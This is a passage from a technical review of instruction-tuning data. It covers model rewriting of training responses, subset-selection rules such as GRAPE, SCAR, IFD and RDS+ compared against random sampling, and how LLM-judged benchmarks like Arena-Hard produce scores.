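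Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, start from web pages, which have no instructions. They fine-tune Llama-2-70B to write the question a page would answer. A second fine-tuned model scores how well the question and page fit, and only the pairs with the top score, 13.6% of the total, pass this filter. Llama-2-70B-chat then turns the page into a direct answer. They prompt it to copy text where possible and to try not to add facts.

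Nguyen and colleagues tested the filter and the rewriting separately and together by fine-tuning Llama-2-70B on 51,200 examples. GPT-4 compared the fine-tuned model's answers with text-davinci-003's. The model won 87.4% of the comparisons with filtering alone, 90.5% with rewriting alone and 91.7% with both. Rewriting an answer therefore helped more than checking whether it fitted the question. With Llama-2-7B and 12,800 examples, the win rates were 71.7%, 73.4% and 74.4%, which is the same order with smaller gaps. For the smaller model, they also tried three lengths of training and reported the best result, which makes small differences less reliable.

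Llama-2-70B-chat also answered the same questions without seeing the web pages. Training on 25,600 of these answers gave a win rate of 87.6%, compared with 90.2% for the same number of rewritten pages. The answers written from scratch were longer, averaging 567 tokens against 468, so the rewritten pages' higher win rate doesn't come from longer training text. The web pages probably contributed information or variety that the model would not have produced alone.

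### Better content or more familiar wording

The most obvious explanation for all these gains is that rewriting improves the content by correcting mistakes and filling in missing steps. Another is that it makes the text more predictable to the student, the model that trains on it. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, argue for the second. They found that Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, both already tuned as assistants, assigned much lower perplexity to model-written answers than to human-written ones, even when the model-written answers came from a different model.

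They trained the student models on 1,000 problems at a time and scored them against known answers. Mistral-7B solved 41.3% of GSM8K problems before training, 43.4% after training on people's solutions, and 59.7% after training on GPT-4's solutions to the same problems. The gap was wider when it trained on algebra problems from another task. People's solutions to those problems lowered its GSM8K score to 26.4%, while GPT-4's solutions raised it to 55.3%.

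GPT-4's solutions were also more detailed, so Ren and colleagues asked it for still more detail.

| Algebra solutions used for training | Average tokens | Accuracy on algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 162 | 20.6% |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 329 | 30.2% |
| GPT-4, asked to go step by step | 452 | 23.9% |
| GPT-4, adding steps to people's solutions in their style | 484 | 22.3% |

If detail were the main cause, the last two rows would have the highest scores.

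A more direct test used GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 to paraphrase answers, then compared versions with the same meaning but different perplexity. In all 12 comparisons, training on the lower-perplexity version produced the better model. With Mistral-7B and GPT-4's algebra answers, for instance, accuracy was 30.3% at a perplexity of 2.10 and 23.1% at 4.66. The advantage was usually smaller on commonsense questions, and in one case it was a tenth of a point.

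The six scores for Claude's lower-perplexity answers exactly match those for its direct answers, so the two sets are probably the same. If so, the test compares original answers with paraphrases. This weakens the test, because a paraphrase with twice the perplexity may also be clumsier or contain new mistakes.

Two other experiments avoid most of that problem. In one, Mistral-7B rewrote people's solutions in its own style, and Ren and colleagues kept only the rewrites that still reached the right answer. Training on these gave 51.0% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 43.4% for the originals, although no stronger model had added any knowledge. In the other, GPT-4 corrected Mistral-7B's answers with as few changes as possible. The corrected answers were shorter and more predictable than GPT-4's own answers, and on average about as useful for training. They gave 56.2% on GSM8K and 31.4% on algebra,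 compared with 59.7% and 30.2% for GPT-4's own answers.

### Picking the response the student finds most probable

Zhang, Dai and Peng, in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, turned this explanation into a method called GRAPE. It collects several responses to the same instruction, runs the untuned student over each, and trains on the one to which the student gives the highest probability:

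$$y_i^{*} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{R}_i} P_{\theta_0}(y \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the instruction, $\mathcal{R}_i$ is the set of candidate responses and $\theta_0$ is the student's parameters before training. Ordinary perplexity filters decide which instructions to keep. GRAPE keeps every instruction and chooses among its responses, so it compares a poem only with other responses to the same instruction.

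In the first experiment, six models wrote solutions to about 80,800 problems in coding, mathematics and logic, and Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions with correct answers. They then trained four student models and averaged their scores on coding and mathematics tests.

| Student | Original dataset | Llama-3.1-405B's solutions | Three times as many solutions | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
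| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

GRAPE did best with every student. Having more correct final answers can't easily explain its lead over the strongest writer's solutions, because all the new candidates had passed the answer check.

The second experiment includes the random and lowest-probability controls. Zhang and colleagues combined the fine-tuning data for the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models with the preferred answers from their preference data. This gave 350,400 instructions with at least two responses each, about a million responses in all. The figures below average four tests scored without a judge: BBH, MMLU, MATH and LeetCode, a set of programming problems. (The paper labels the lowest-probability row "Highest", presumably meaning the highest loss.)

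| Student | Lowest probability | Random | Highest probability (GRAPE) | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.1 | 43.2 | 46.4 | 45.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.2 | 37.1 | 41.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.3 | 61.4 | 62.7 | 59.6 |

The lowest, random and highest choices rank in the same order for all three students, as the explanation predicts. Most of the differences come from MATH and LeetCode, while MMLU barely changes. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0, the same three choices gave Qwen2.5-7B win rates of 8.0%, 16.1% and 20.0%.

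GRAPE may also work partly by picking better sources. For all three students, choosing a response at random gave a higher overall average than using only the original fine-tuning answers, so the preferred answers were probably better training data. A rule that picked more of them would improve results for reasons unrelated to predictability. Zhang and colleagues removed differences between writers by having Qwen2.5-72B write ten answers to every instruction. Training Mistral-7B on GRAPE's choices among them gave a length-adjusted win rate of 28.1%, compared with 25.8% for the standard set of Qwen2.5-72B's answers. This gain is much smaller, and the win rates depend on a judge.

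Length also affects the choice, because the formula uses the probability of the whole response, which falls with every added token. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give about 0.00098, and twenty tokens with a probability of 0.6 each give about 0.00004. The shorter response would therefore be chosen, although each token of the longer one is easier to predict. Averaging per token would reverse the choice but introduce the step-length problem that Wang, Miao and colleagues found, which made the most probable reasoning traces poor training data. The advantage of familiar text is therefore well supported for short answers but may not hold for long reasoning traces.

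### Making the style uniform

Li, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, propose that consistency also matters. Answers written by many people vary in layout, sentence structure and approach, while a single model tends to answer in much the same way each time. They compare people's answers with two kinds of model answer, one rewritten from the human version and one written from scratch, using requests from LIMA and, for code, from Stack Exchange.

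Li, Hua and colleagues kept only examples whose rewritten version was about as surprising as the human one, which left 407 LIMA requests and 944 coding requests. They trained Llama-3-8B on the LIMA examples and CodeLlama-7B on the coding examples. Llama-3-70B judged the general answers, and programs tested the code.

| Writer of the training answers | Win rate, general requests | Code solved at first attempt |
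|---|---|---|
| People | 1.93% | 26.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, rewriting | 3.64% | 29.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, from scratch | 5.67% | 31.0% |
| Llama-2-70B, rewriting | 3.96% | 29.8% |
| Llama-2-70B, from scratch | 6.25% | 30.9% |
| Llama-2-13B, rewriting | 3.77% | 26.6% |
| Llama-2-13B, from scratch | 6.22% | 26.4% |

Training on GPT-3.5-Turbo's rewrites nearly doubled the win rate, even though GPT-4 rated them slightly less helpful and less correct than the LIMA originals, so better content probably doesn't explain the gain. The rewrites were more uniform in form, but their perplexities varied about as much as the human answers' did.

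The Llama-2-13B rows show how far a judge's verdict can differ from accuracy. GPT-4 gave the general answers that the 13B model wrote from scratch a correctness score of 3.48, below the 4.14 for people's answers, yet training on the model's answers tripled the win rate. The model's code answers scored 1.70, compared with 3.70 for people's, and training on them didn't improve test results. Quality fell further in code, so the two columns aren't a perfect comparison. The judge may also favor students trained on text from a related Llama model.

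Uniformity and predictability are hard to separate here because the LIMA answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote from scratch had perplexities that were both much less varied and lower overall than those of people's answers. Li, Hua and colleagues trained a small ranking model, also called SCAR, to score answers a model wrote from scratch above rewrites, and rewrites above people's answers, as long as all were of adequate quality. Selecting data with this ranker generally gave better results than selecting the answers with the lowest perplexity, and this result favors uniformity.

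OLMo-7B had a win rate of 5.64% when fine-tuned on the 5,000 examples SCAR ranked highest in the Tülu 2 mixture, compared with 3.86% when fine-tuned on all 320,000. But SCAR may simply have learned to recognize model-written text, which would be useful in a pool that also contains human answers. When GPT-3.5-Turbo had written every answer in a coding pool, SCAR's lead over other methods was typically only 1 to 3 points.

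SCAR and the back-and-forth study disagree about whether a model should rewrite an existing answer or write a new one. SCAR favors writing a new one, but its filter had removed the rewrites that differed most from the human answers in how surprising they were. The back-and-forth study also used far more examples, drawn from web pages with information that the model may not have known.

### Errors, lost variety and the choice of writer

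A rewriter can introduce errors into a correct answer. When Ren and colleagues had Mistral-7B rewrite people's solutions, 91% of the commonsense answers and 74% of the GSM8K answers passed their answer check, but only 24% of the algebra answers did. They could discard the failures because each problem had a known answer. The check also passed some commonsense answers in which Mistral-7B chose the right option without sound reasoning. Mistral-7B scored 58.6% on commonsense questions after training on its own "correct" answers, compared with 68.0% after training on people's answers.

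Open-ended text has no such check. One of Nguyen and colleagues' web pages had a single sentence announcing that Apple had completed its purchase of Shazam, a music app. Although its prompt asked it to try not to add facts, Llama-2-70B-chat expanded the sentence into a full press release with quotations from both companies' chief executives, none of which appeared in the source. A judge that rewards detail could well prefer the version with the quotations.

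Rewriting also makes a dataset less varied. Nguyen and colleagues used a tagging model to count the distinct topics and intentions in each response. The average for the filtered web pages fell from 8.3 to 6.6 after rewriting, which was still higher than the average of 4.4 for the answers in Alpaca-GPT4.

Zhang, Dai and Peng found a larger drop when they trained a model on solutions written by another copy of it, which should be the most familiar text. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on solutions from Llama-3.1-70B, had it write new solutions, and trained a fresh copy of Mistral-7B on those. Accuracy on MATH fell from 18.2% to 15.9%. They attribute this to reduced variety, though the student's own mistakes may have contributed. In their more successful experiments, Ren and colleagues also used text in the student's style, but they gave the rewriter a correct solution or had GPT-4 fix the errors.

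The evidence is mixed on whether responses from a stronger model make better training data. In GRAPE's first experiment, training on Llama-3.1-405B's solutions gave better results than training on the original dataset for one student model, equal results for another and worse results for the other two. Mistral-7B reached a length-adjusted win rate of 26.9% after training on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma's answers to open-ended requests, but only 16.3% after training on Llama-3.1-405B's answers. But Nguyen and colleagues got worse text when they replaced their 70-billion-parameter rewriter with the 7-billion-parameter version, and in SCAR, the weakest model used to write answers was the only one whose code answers didn't help.

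The model that writes the responses apparently has to be good enough to get the answers right. Beyond that, how well its text fits the student model can matter more than how strong it is. These writing models date from 2022 to 2024. A current model would make far fewer mistakes in school algebra, but its wording wouldn't necessarily fit a small student any better.

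## Random sampling and comparisons on large data pools

Choosing a random sample takes almost no work, and the sample keeps roughly the same mix of tasks, sources and quality as its pool. A selection rule is therefore worth using only if its subset trains a better model than a random subset of the same size. Beating the full pool is a weaker test, because random subsets sometimes do that too, so the gain may not come from the rule. Xia and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on five random sets of 10,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, and the models scored between 81.7% and 83.5% on GSM8K. Training on the whole pool of a million examples gave 80.1%.

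Random subsets also leave little room for improvement. Across all the benchmarks in that study, training on 10,000 random examples gave Qwen2-7B about 76% of the improvement it got from the full pool, and Llama-3-8B about 70%.

### Choosing 10,000 examples from a million

Xia and colleagues tested six rules that need no outside grader, including LESS and IFD. Of the other four, cross-entropy keeps the examples with the highest total loss, which grows with the length of the response. SelectIT has language models rate each example from 1 to 5 and accounts for their confidence. DiverseEvol repeatedly trains a model and adds the examples farthest from those already selected. ZIP builds a set that compresses poorly, since repetitive text compresses well.

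They applied each rule to OpenHermes and to about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. The table gives the average of six scores: BBH, GSM8K, HumanEval, MMLU, and the strict and loose versions of IFEval.

| Selection rule | OpenHermes, Llama-3-8B | OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | WildChat, Llama-3-8B | WildChat, Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random draws | 51.64–54.01 | 57.04–59.26 | 52.79–54.35 | 58.52–59.55 |
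| LESS | 50.79 | 55.50 | 53.52 | 53.81 |
| IFD | 48.69 | 55.13 | 53.08 | 57.43 |
| SelectIT | 51.79 | 57.99 | 51.15 | 58.72 |
| Cross-entropy | 47.59 | 54.02 | 54.10 | 60.39 |
| DiverseEvol | 53.45 | 59.58 | 52.06 | 59.70 |
| ZIP | 52.89 | 58.76 | 54.59 | 60.50 |
| Longest within clusters | 56.23 | 58.20 | 55.51 | 58.58 |
| Full pool | 57.17 | 59.73 | 54.58 | 61.65 |

The six rules produced 24 results. Ten fall below the worst random draw, nine fall within the random range, and five exceed the best draw, each by less than a point. DiverseEvol took five to seven days on eight A100 chips to select data, and ZIP took about a week to choose 50,000 examples.

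The comparison is somewhat unfair to two of the rules. LESS selects data that resemble a target task, but Xia and colleagues gave it 1,000 random examples from the pool as its target because they wanted one general-purpose model. They also simplified DiverseEvol, which would otherwise have needed more than a terabyte of memory.

They found no rule significantly better than random selection, with p-values from 0.30 to 0.92. But the test had little chance of detecting a difference. It seems to rank individual benchmark scores, which range from about 33 to 83, so a consistent gain of two points would barely change the order. Ranking the averages wouldn't have helped. If a rule has one run and random selection has five, the rule comes first by chance one time in six, so the p-value can't go below 0.17. The results are good evidence that any gains are small, but they can't rule out a gain of a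 point or so.

Xia and colleagues also tried a version of the length rule. They sorted the pool into clusters and took the longest examples from each cluster, in proportion to the cluster's size. With Llama-3-8B, this selection beat every random draw on both pools, and on WildChat it also beat training on the full pool. With Qwen2-7B, it scored within the range of the random draws on both pools. Xia and colleagues suggest that weaker base models benefit more from long texts.

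About two thirds of Llama's gain over the average random draw on OpenHermes comes from IFEval, which counts twice in the average score. The gain also shrank with more data. With 50,000 examples from OpenHermes, the length rule scored 55.35 and the best random draw 55.62, although the rule kept its lead on WildChat. The longest examples also contain more text, and the study has no random set with the same number of tokens.

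### Choosing examples that resemble the target task

Ivison and colleagues got a much better result for one method, RDS+, on pools of 200,000 and 5.8 million examples. RDS+ needs some examples of the target task, and it works as follows:

1. Run a language model, here Llama-2-7B before any fine-tuning, over every example in the pool and every target example. For each token, record the hidden state, the list of numbers that the model's last layer produces.
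2. Average the hidden states in each example, giving later tokens more weight.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between every pool example and every target example.
4. Go through the target examples in turn. For each one, add the most similar pool example that is still available, and repeat until the set is large enough.

If an example has $L$ tokens with hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_L$, its average is

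$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}$$

In a three-token example, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Later tokens get more weight because the model has processed more of the text by the time it reaches them. The weighting has a modest effect on the average score, which fell from 46.4 to 45.8 with equal weights and to 45.4 with only the final token.

Selecting examples for each task in turn matters more when one training set has to cover several tasks. GSM8K examples tend to have higher similarities than AlpacaEval examples, so ranking by average similarity would mostly select mathematics data. In a test with seven tasks, selecting for each task in turn scored 50.9, while ranking by the average scored 47.9.

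In the main experiment, Ivison and colleagues used each rule to choose 10,000 examples and trained Llama-2-7B on them. They evaluated the resulting models on seven tests: MMLU, GSM8K, BBH, TyDiQA, HumanEval, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) and the original AlpacaEval. For the methods that use target examples, they made a separate selection for each test. Balanced random sampling draws equally from each source dataset in the pool.

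| Selection rule | Average, pool of 200,000 | Average, pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| NV-Embed similarity | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| GTR similarity | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

NV-Embed and GTR are ready-made embedding models. LESS was too expensive to run on the larger pool.

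Several methods got worse when they had more examples to choose from. Balanced random sampling also fell by 1.1 points, so the small declines mean little, but IFD fell by 2.9 and highest perplexity by 3.8. A likely reason is that selecting 10,000 examples means taking the top 5% of the small pool but the top 0.2% of the large one. The stricter cutoff finds closer matches to the task when examples are ranked by similarity, but may just find stranger text when they are ranked by perplexity.

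On the larger pool, RDS+ scored 33.9 on GSM8K and 53.5 on AlpacaEval, while balanced random sampling scored 16.5 and 29.0. Those two tests account for nearly two thirds of RDS+'s overall lead. AlpacaEval is the only one of the seven tests that uses a judge, and RDS+ still leads on the average of the other six, 50.0 to 43.2.

RDS+ used between 8 (for GSM8K) and 500 (for SQuAD) target examples, while random sampling used none. Ivison and colleagues therefore checked whether the target examples had to come from the tests. They chose a single set of 326,000 training examples for all seven tasks. RDS+ averaged 50.9 with target examples from the tests and 50.4 with prompts from Arena-Hard, compared with 47.5 for balanced random sampling and 49.5 for the human-curated Tülu 2 mixture.

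On the Tülu 3 pool, RDS+ did worse than balanced random sampling when it used Arena-Hard prompts instead of examples from the tests. With Llama-3.1-8B and 939,000 training examples, RDS+ scored 67.3 with Arena-Hard prompts and 76.1 with test examples, while balanced random sampling scored 74.7. The Arena-Hard version had the highest AlpacaEval score, 84.5, but scored only 66.3 on SQuAD, where random sampling scored 87.4. RDS+ is a good way to prepare a model for known tasks, but it doesn't reliably produce a good general assistant.

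### How the choice of test reverses the result for IFD

The same conflict between tests is clearest in the results for IFD on the pool of 200,000.

| Selection rule | AlpacaEval | SQuAD | TyDiQA | MMLU | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFD | 45.9 | 57.9 | 38.7 | 42.6 | 38.7 |
| Balanced random | 33.2 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 45.4 | 42.2 |
| RDS+ | 42.3 | 88.2 | 52.3 | 47.0 | 46.4 |

IFD's rank depends on the benchmark. It is the best method in the study on AlpacaEval and the worst on SQuAD, TyDiQA and MMLU. On AlpacaEval, it beats balanced random sampling by 12.7 points and also beats RDS+, even though RDS+ had 50 AlpacaEval examples to work from. Over the six tests with known answers, IFD averages 37.5 and balanced random sampling averages 43.7, although IFD leads by about a point on both GSM8K and HumanEval.

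With 326,000 examples, the split between benchmarks became extreme. IFD scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, above the Tülu 2 mixture's 54.4, but only 17.0 on SQuAD, where balanced random sampling scored 87.9.

The examples IFD selects probably explain much of this. Ivison and colleagues found that it strongly favored ShareGPT's chatbot conversations, and training on text from GPT models tends to raise AlpacaEval scores. In SQuAD and TyDiQA, the answer is short and taken from a passage, and IFD tends to filter out training examples whose responses reuse text from the prompt.

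The scoring of SQuAD makes the drop look worse. It uses F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer) and recall (the share of the reference's words that the model gives):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the reference answer is "Santa Clara" and the model writes a correct ten-word sentence that includes it. Recall is 1 and precision is 0.2, so the score is 0.33. Ivison and colleagues noticed this problem in early trials and put three worked examples in each SQuAD prompt to encourage short answers. A model trained on chatty conversations might still answer at length, so part of the drop in SQuAD scores probably comes from a change in answer format rather than a loss of reading ability. AlpacaEval doesn't penalize full sentences this way.

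### Counting the cost of selection

A comparison at equal subset size still favors elaborate rules, because random sampling leaves computing time unused that could go into training on more examples. Yin and Rush write the fairer condition as a limit on the total:

$$C_{\text{train}}(S) + \sum_{x \in D} C_{\text{score}}(x) \le K$$

Here $S$ is the chosen subset, $D$ is the whole pool and $K$ is the computing budget. The sum covers every example in the pool, so scoring takes as much compute for a small subset as for a large one. They found LESS rarely worth its compute in experiments that trained on at most about 100 million tokens.

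Ivison and colleagues extended the comparison to larger sets. A model with $N$ parameters needs roughly $2N$ operations to read a token and $6N$ to train on it. If examples have equal lengths and training makes two passes, the cost of reading a pool of $P$ examples, relative to training on $D$ of them, is

$$\frac{2NP}{2 \times 6ND} = \frac{P}{6D}$$

Choosing 10,000 examples from 5.8 million therefore takes about 97 times as much compute as training on them. The ratio falls to 3 when selecting 326,000 examples and to 0.4 when selecting 2.5 million. Ivison and colleagues' formula gives twice these figures, apparently because it counts two passes over the pool. In practice, RDS+ took 87 GPU-hours to process the Tülu 3 pool, while training on 10,000 examples took about half a GPU-hour.

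When total compute was equal, random sampling did better than RDS+ for small selections, and RDS+ did better from about 326,000 examples. At that size, RDS+ also came within 0.1 point of training on the entire pool. Selection is therefore hardest to justify in the usual research setting of 10,000 examples and a large pool, unless the developer can reuse the stored hidden states or select with a smaller model. Ivison and colleagues tried several selecting models on a pool of 100,000. The average score over eight trained models was 61.9 when a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model selected the data, 63.0 with Llama-2-7B, and 62.4 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

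### Why random subsets do well

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, propose that random sampling succeeds because the subset covers the whole range of examples in the pool. Rules that favor difficult examples tend to draw from a few parts of that range and leave out the rest.

One study compared random sampling with five measures of difficulty, including perplexity and VoG, which measures how much an example's gradients vary during training. The training data were three sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and the models were Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. Random sampling consistently matched the difficulty measures and often beat them.

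To measure coverage, they take the untuned model's hidden state at the last token of each example and sort the pool into clusters. Let $P(j)$ be the share of the pool in cluster $j$, $Q(j)$ the share of the subset in it, and $M$ the average of $P$ and $Q$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two distributions is

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j P(j)\log\frac{P(j)}{M(j)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j Q(j)\log\frac{Q(j)}{M(j)}$$

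The divergence is zero when the subset has the same proportions as the pool. Suppose half the pool is arithmetic and half is letter writing. With natural logarithms, a subset that is 90% arithmetic has a divergence of 0.10, and one that is entirely arithmetic has 0.22. Pandia and colleagues averaged the divergence over many cluster counts and several random starts, because a single clustering can be misleading.

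Random subsets always had the lowest divergence from the pool. Subsets with lower divergence also tended to produce more accurate models. For the six combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy across rules and subset sizes ranged from −0.71 to −0.90.

These correlations probably overstate the effect, because they mix subsets that range from 1% to 75% of the data. A 1% subset will usually diverge more from the pool than a 75% subset, and a model trained on it would be weaker anyway. Correlations among subsets of the same size would be more convincing. Pandia and colleagues leave open whether coverage causes the better results.

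They then tested coverage more directly with a rule that ignores difficulty. To choose 500 examples, it sorts the pool into 500 clusters and picks one example at random from each. On the three question sets, this only tied with random sampling. The coverage account predicts this result, since a few hundred random questions from one fairly uniform dataset already represent it well.

When the pool is varied, a random sample can miss rare kinds of request. If one kind makes up 0.5% of the pool, a random sample of 500 will contain two or three examples of it on average, and none about 8% of the time. Pandia and colleagues repeated the test on 50,000 examples from the Tülu 3 mixture, training OLMo-2-7B on subsets of five sizes.

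| Test and rule | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% | Full 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, coverage | 61.6 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 62.1 | 62.6 | 62.2 |
| MMLU, random | 60.9 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 61.7 | 62.2 |
| BBH, coverage | 48.6 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 48.4 | 48.5 |
| BBH, random | 47.4 | 48.8 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 48.5 |
| HumanEval, coverage | 30.5 | 31.8 | 34.9 | 39.6 | 40.2 | 45.9 |
| HumanEval, random | 30.8 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 36.4 | 37.5 | 45.9 |

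Coverage wins 11 of the 15 comparisons, ties one and loses three. Its average lead is 0.7 points, so this is a modest win.

The clustering rule takes one example from each cluster, whatever the cluster's size, so rare kinds of request get more than their share and the rule doesn't aim for the lowest divergence. Its advantage on Tülu 3 may therefore come from balance rather than from matching the pool's proportions. Ivison and colleagues' results partly support this. On the Tülu 2 pool, which consists mostly of two sources, balanced random sampling beat ordinary random sampling by 47.5 to 44.5 when each chose 326,000 examples. On the Tülu 3 pool, the two were practically equal.

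The clustering experiments by Xia and colleagues also fit the coverage account. Picking the highest-scoring examples within each cluster, instead of from the whole OpenHermes pool, raised the average for cross-entropy selection from 47.6 to 52.5 with Llama-3-8B and from 54.0 to 57.2 with Qwen2-7B. LESS gained less than a point, and IFD improved with Llama but not with Qwen. All four rules they tried with clustering still scored below the average random draw for both models. Pandia and colleagues likewise found that choosing the most surprising example in each cluster was no better than choosing one at random. The scores add little if score-based rules improve mainly by becoming more like random sampling.

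### Other 2026 tests

Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, tested a larger and newer model, the 16-billion-parameter Ling-mini-2.0. They chose 70,000 examples from the two million that its developers had used for fine-tuning, and averaged each method's results over five runs on four tests with known answers.

| Selection rule | Average |
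|---|---|
| Full pool | 83.25 |
| Random | 82.58 |
| RDS+ | 82.60 |
| Middle perplexity | 81.87 |
| Longest responses | 74.24 |
| RDS+ with whitening | 83.96 |

On this pool, RDS+ only matched random sampling, which came within 0.7 points of training on the full pool. The developers had already balanced the data, so RDS+ had less to fix than in the Tülu 2 pool, which was lopsided and of mixed quality.

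Shu and colleagues improved RDS+ with whitening, which rescales the hidden states so that their components vary equally and are uncorrelated. This removes repeated information that can dominate the similarity scores. Their method beat random sampling by 1.4 points, though they reported the better of two versions.

Training on the longest responses did very badly, mostly because of BBH, where it scored 57.7, compared with 78.4 for training on random examples. Shu and colleagues cut examples off at 2,048 tokens, so the model may never have seen the endings of many of the longest responses, though they didn't test that explanation. They also chose the longest responses from the whole pool, while Xia and colleagues chose the longest within each cluster, which keeps a wider mix of tasks.

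In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a smaller but mixed pool of 90,000 examples, drawn equally from OpenHermes, the LESS pool and Alpaca. They trained three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and compared random selection with six individual rules. Random selection had the higher reasoning average in 15 of the 18 comparisons. IFD did far worse than random selection with the Qwen models. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B scored 21.2 with IFD's selection and 64.6 with random examples, while the MMLU scores differed by little more than a point.

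Random sampling also tends to catch up as the selection grows. Nayak and colleagues repeated targeted selection with three seeds and found that random subsets often matched or beat popular methods at larger sizes, particularly on TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They also derived an upper limit on how much the best-matched subset can reduce the test loss compared with a random one. The main part of this limit that depends on the subset size $B$ is proportional to

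$$B^{-1/d}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the representation. LESS uses 8,192 dimensions. Increasing $B$ from 500 to 10,000 would then shrink this part by less than 0.1%, so the formula can't explain the speed at which random sampling catches up. It could if the data really vary in far fewer dimensions, as Nayak and colleagues suggest. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have.

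### How much of a gap could be chance

Xia and colleagues' five random draws give a rough idea of the noise. For each combination of model and pool, the standard deviation of the average score is between 0.5 and 0.9 points. If two equally good methods are each run once, the difference between their scores will have a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.3 points, so gaps of up to about 1.4 to 2.5 points could be due to chance. Many published improvements over other rules are around one point.

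Individual benchmarks vary more. Llama-3-8B solved between 42.1% and 49.0% of HumanEval problems, depending only on which 10,000 random OpenHermes examples it trained on. Comparing a selection rule with a single random run can easily make the rule look several points better or worse for coding than it is.

Ivison and colleagues averaged three runs for random sampling but ran every other method once. RDS+'s nine-point lead on the large pool is too big for this to matter, but their ranking of methods that differ by a point or less is much less certain.

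Choosing the best of several attempts also inflates results. Wu and colleagues' method tries 15 combinations of selection rules, keeps the one with the highest score on four benchmarks, and reports its score on the same four. In three searches with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the winners scored 42.23, 42.28 and 41.69. When they reran a selected combination with three random seeds, it averaged 41.61, lower than all three winning scores. A fair control would be the best of 15 random subsets. *Chasing Random* (2024) instead gave random sampling the score of its worst draw when comparing cost and performance. It still found that the selection strategies were not consistently competitive when the dataset, subset size or benchmark changed.

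Training settings add another source of error. Pandia and colleagues tuned the learning rate, batch size and number of passes on full datasets, then used the same settings for every subset. With a batch size of 128 and three passes, a model gets about 12 updates from 500 examples and nearly 1,200 from 50,000. With 500 examples, the smallest size, the model trained on the highest-perplexity subset of Tülu 3 scored 11.5 on BBH, while the one trained on the random subset scored 47.4. A few more passes might have narrowed the gap.

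Many studies also leave the untuned model out of their comparisons. Nayak and colleagues report that in some settings even the strongest selection methods failed to improve on it. In those settings, ranking the subsets only shows which one reduced performance the least.

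## What the evaluation judges reward

In the same study, IFD ranked first on AlpacaEval and last on three tests with known answers, so how good a selection rule looks can depend on whether a language model does the scoring. The benchmark's developers make several choices before a judge produces a score, and each can favor some kinds of answer over others.

### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

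Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, take apart the procedure behind Arena-Hard:

1. The developers chose 500 questions on a wide range of subjects, so only a few cover any one field.
2. They chose a baseline model, an early GPT-4, whose answers every other model has to beat.
3. They wrote a prompt for the judge. It asks the judge to write its own answer, look for mistakes in the two answers, and consider whether they are helpful, relevant, concise and, where needed, creative. It doesn't give these qualities weights.
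4. They chose GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It reads each pair in both orders and picks one of five verdicts, from a clear win for one answer to a clear win for the other.
5. A statistical model turns the 1,000 verdicts on each contestant into one score.

The statistical model is Bradley-Terry, which gives each contestant $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

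A model whose strength score is 1 below the baseline's should beat the baseline about 27% of the time. Since each model gets only one strength score, a terse, accurate model and a polished, careless one can score the same.

Feuer and colleagues changed parts of this procedure one at a time, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and compared the resulting rankings. Dropping the judge's own answer or the second reading made almost no difference. The judge's prompt and the baseline mattered most. A judge can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, so a model's rank depends on which baseline it is compared with.

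Replacing the questions with ones from Reddit forums such as AskHistorians also had little effect on the ranking. Feuer and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores have little to do with subject matter. But the ranking would also stay the same if some models were better at everything.

### How judges weigh style and correctness

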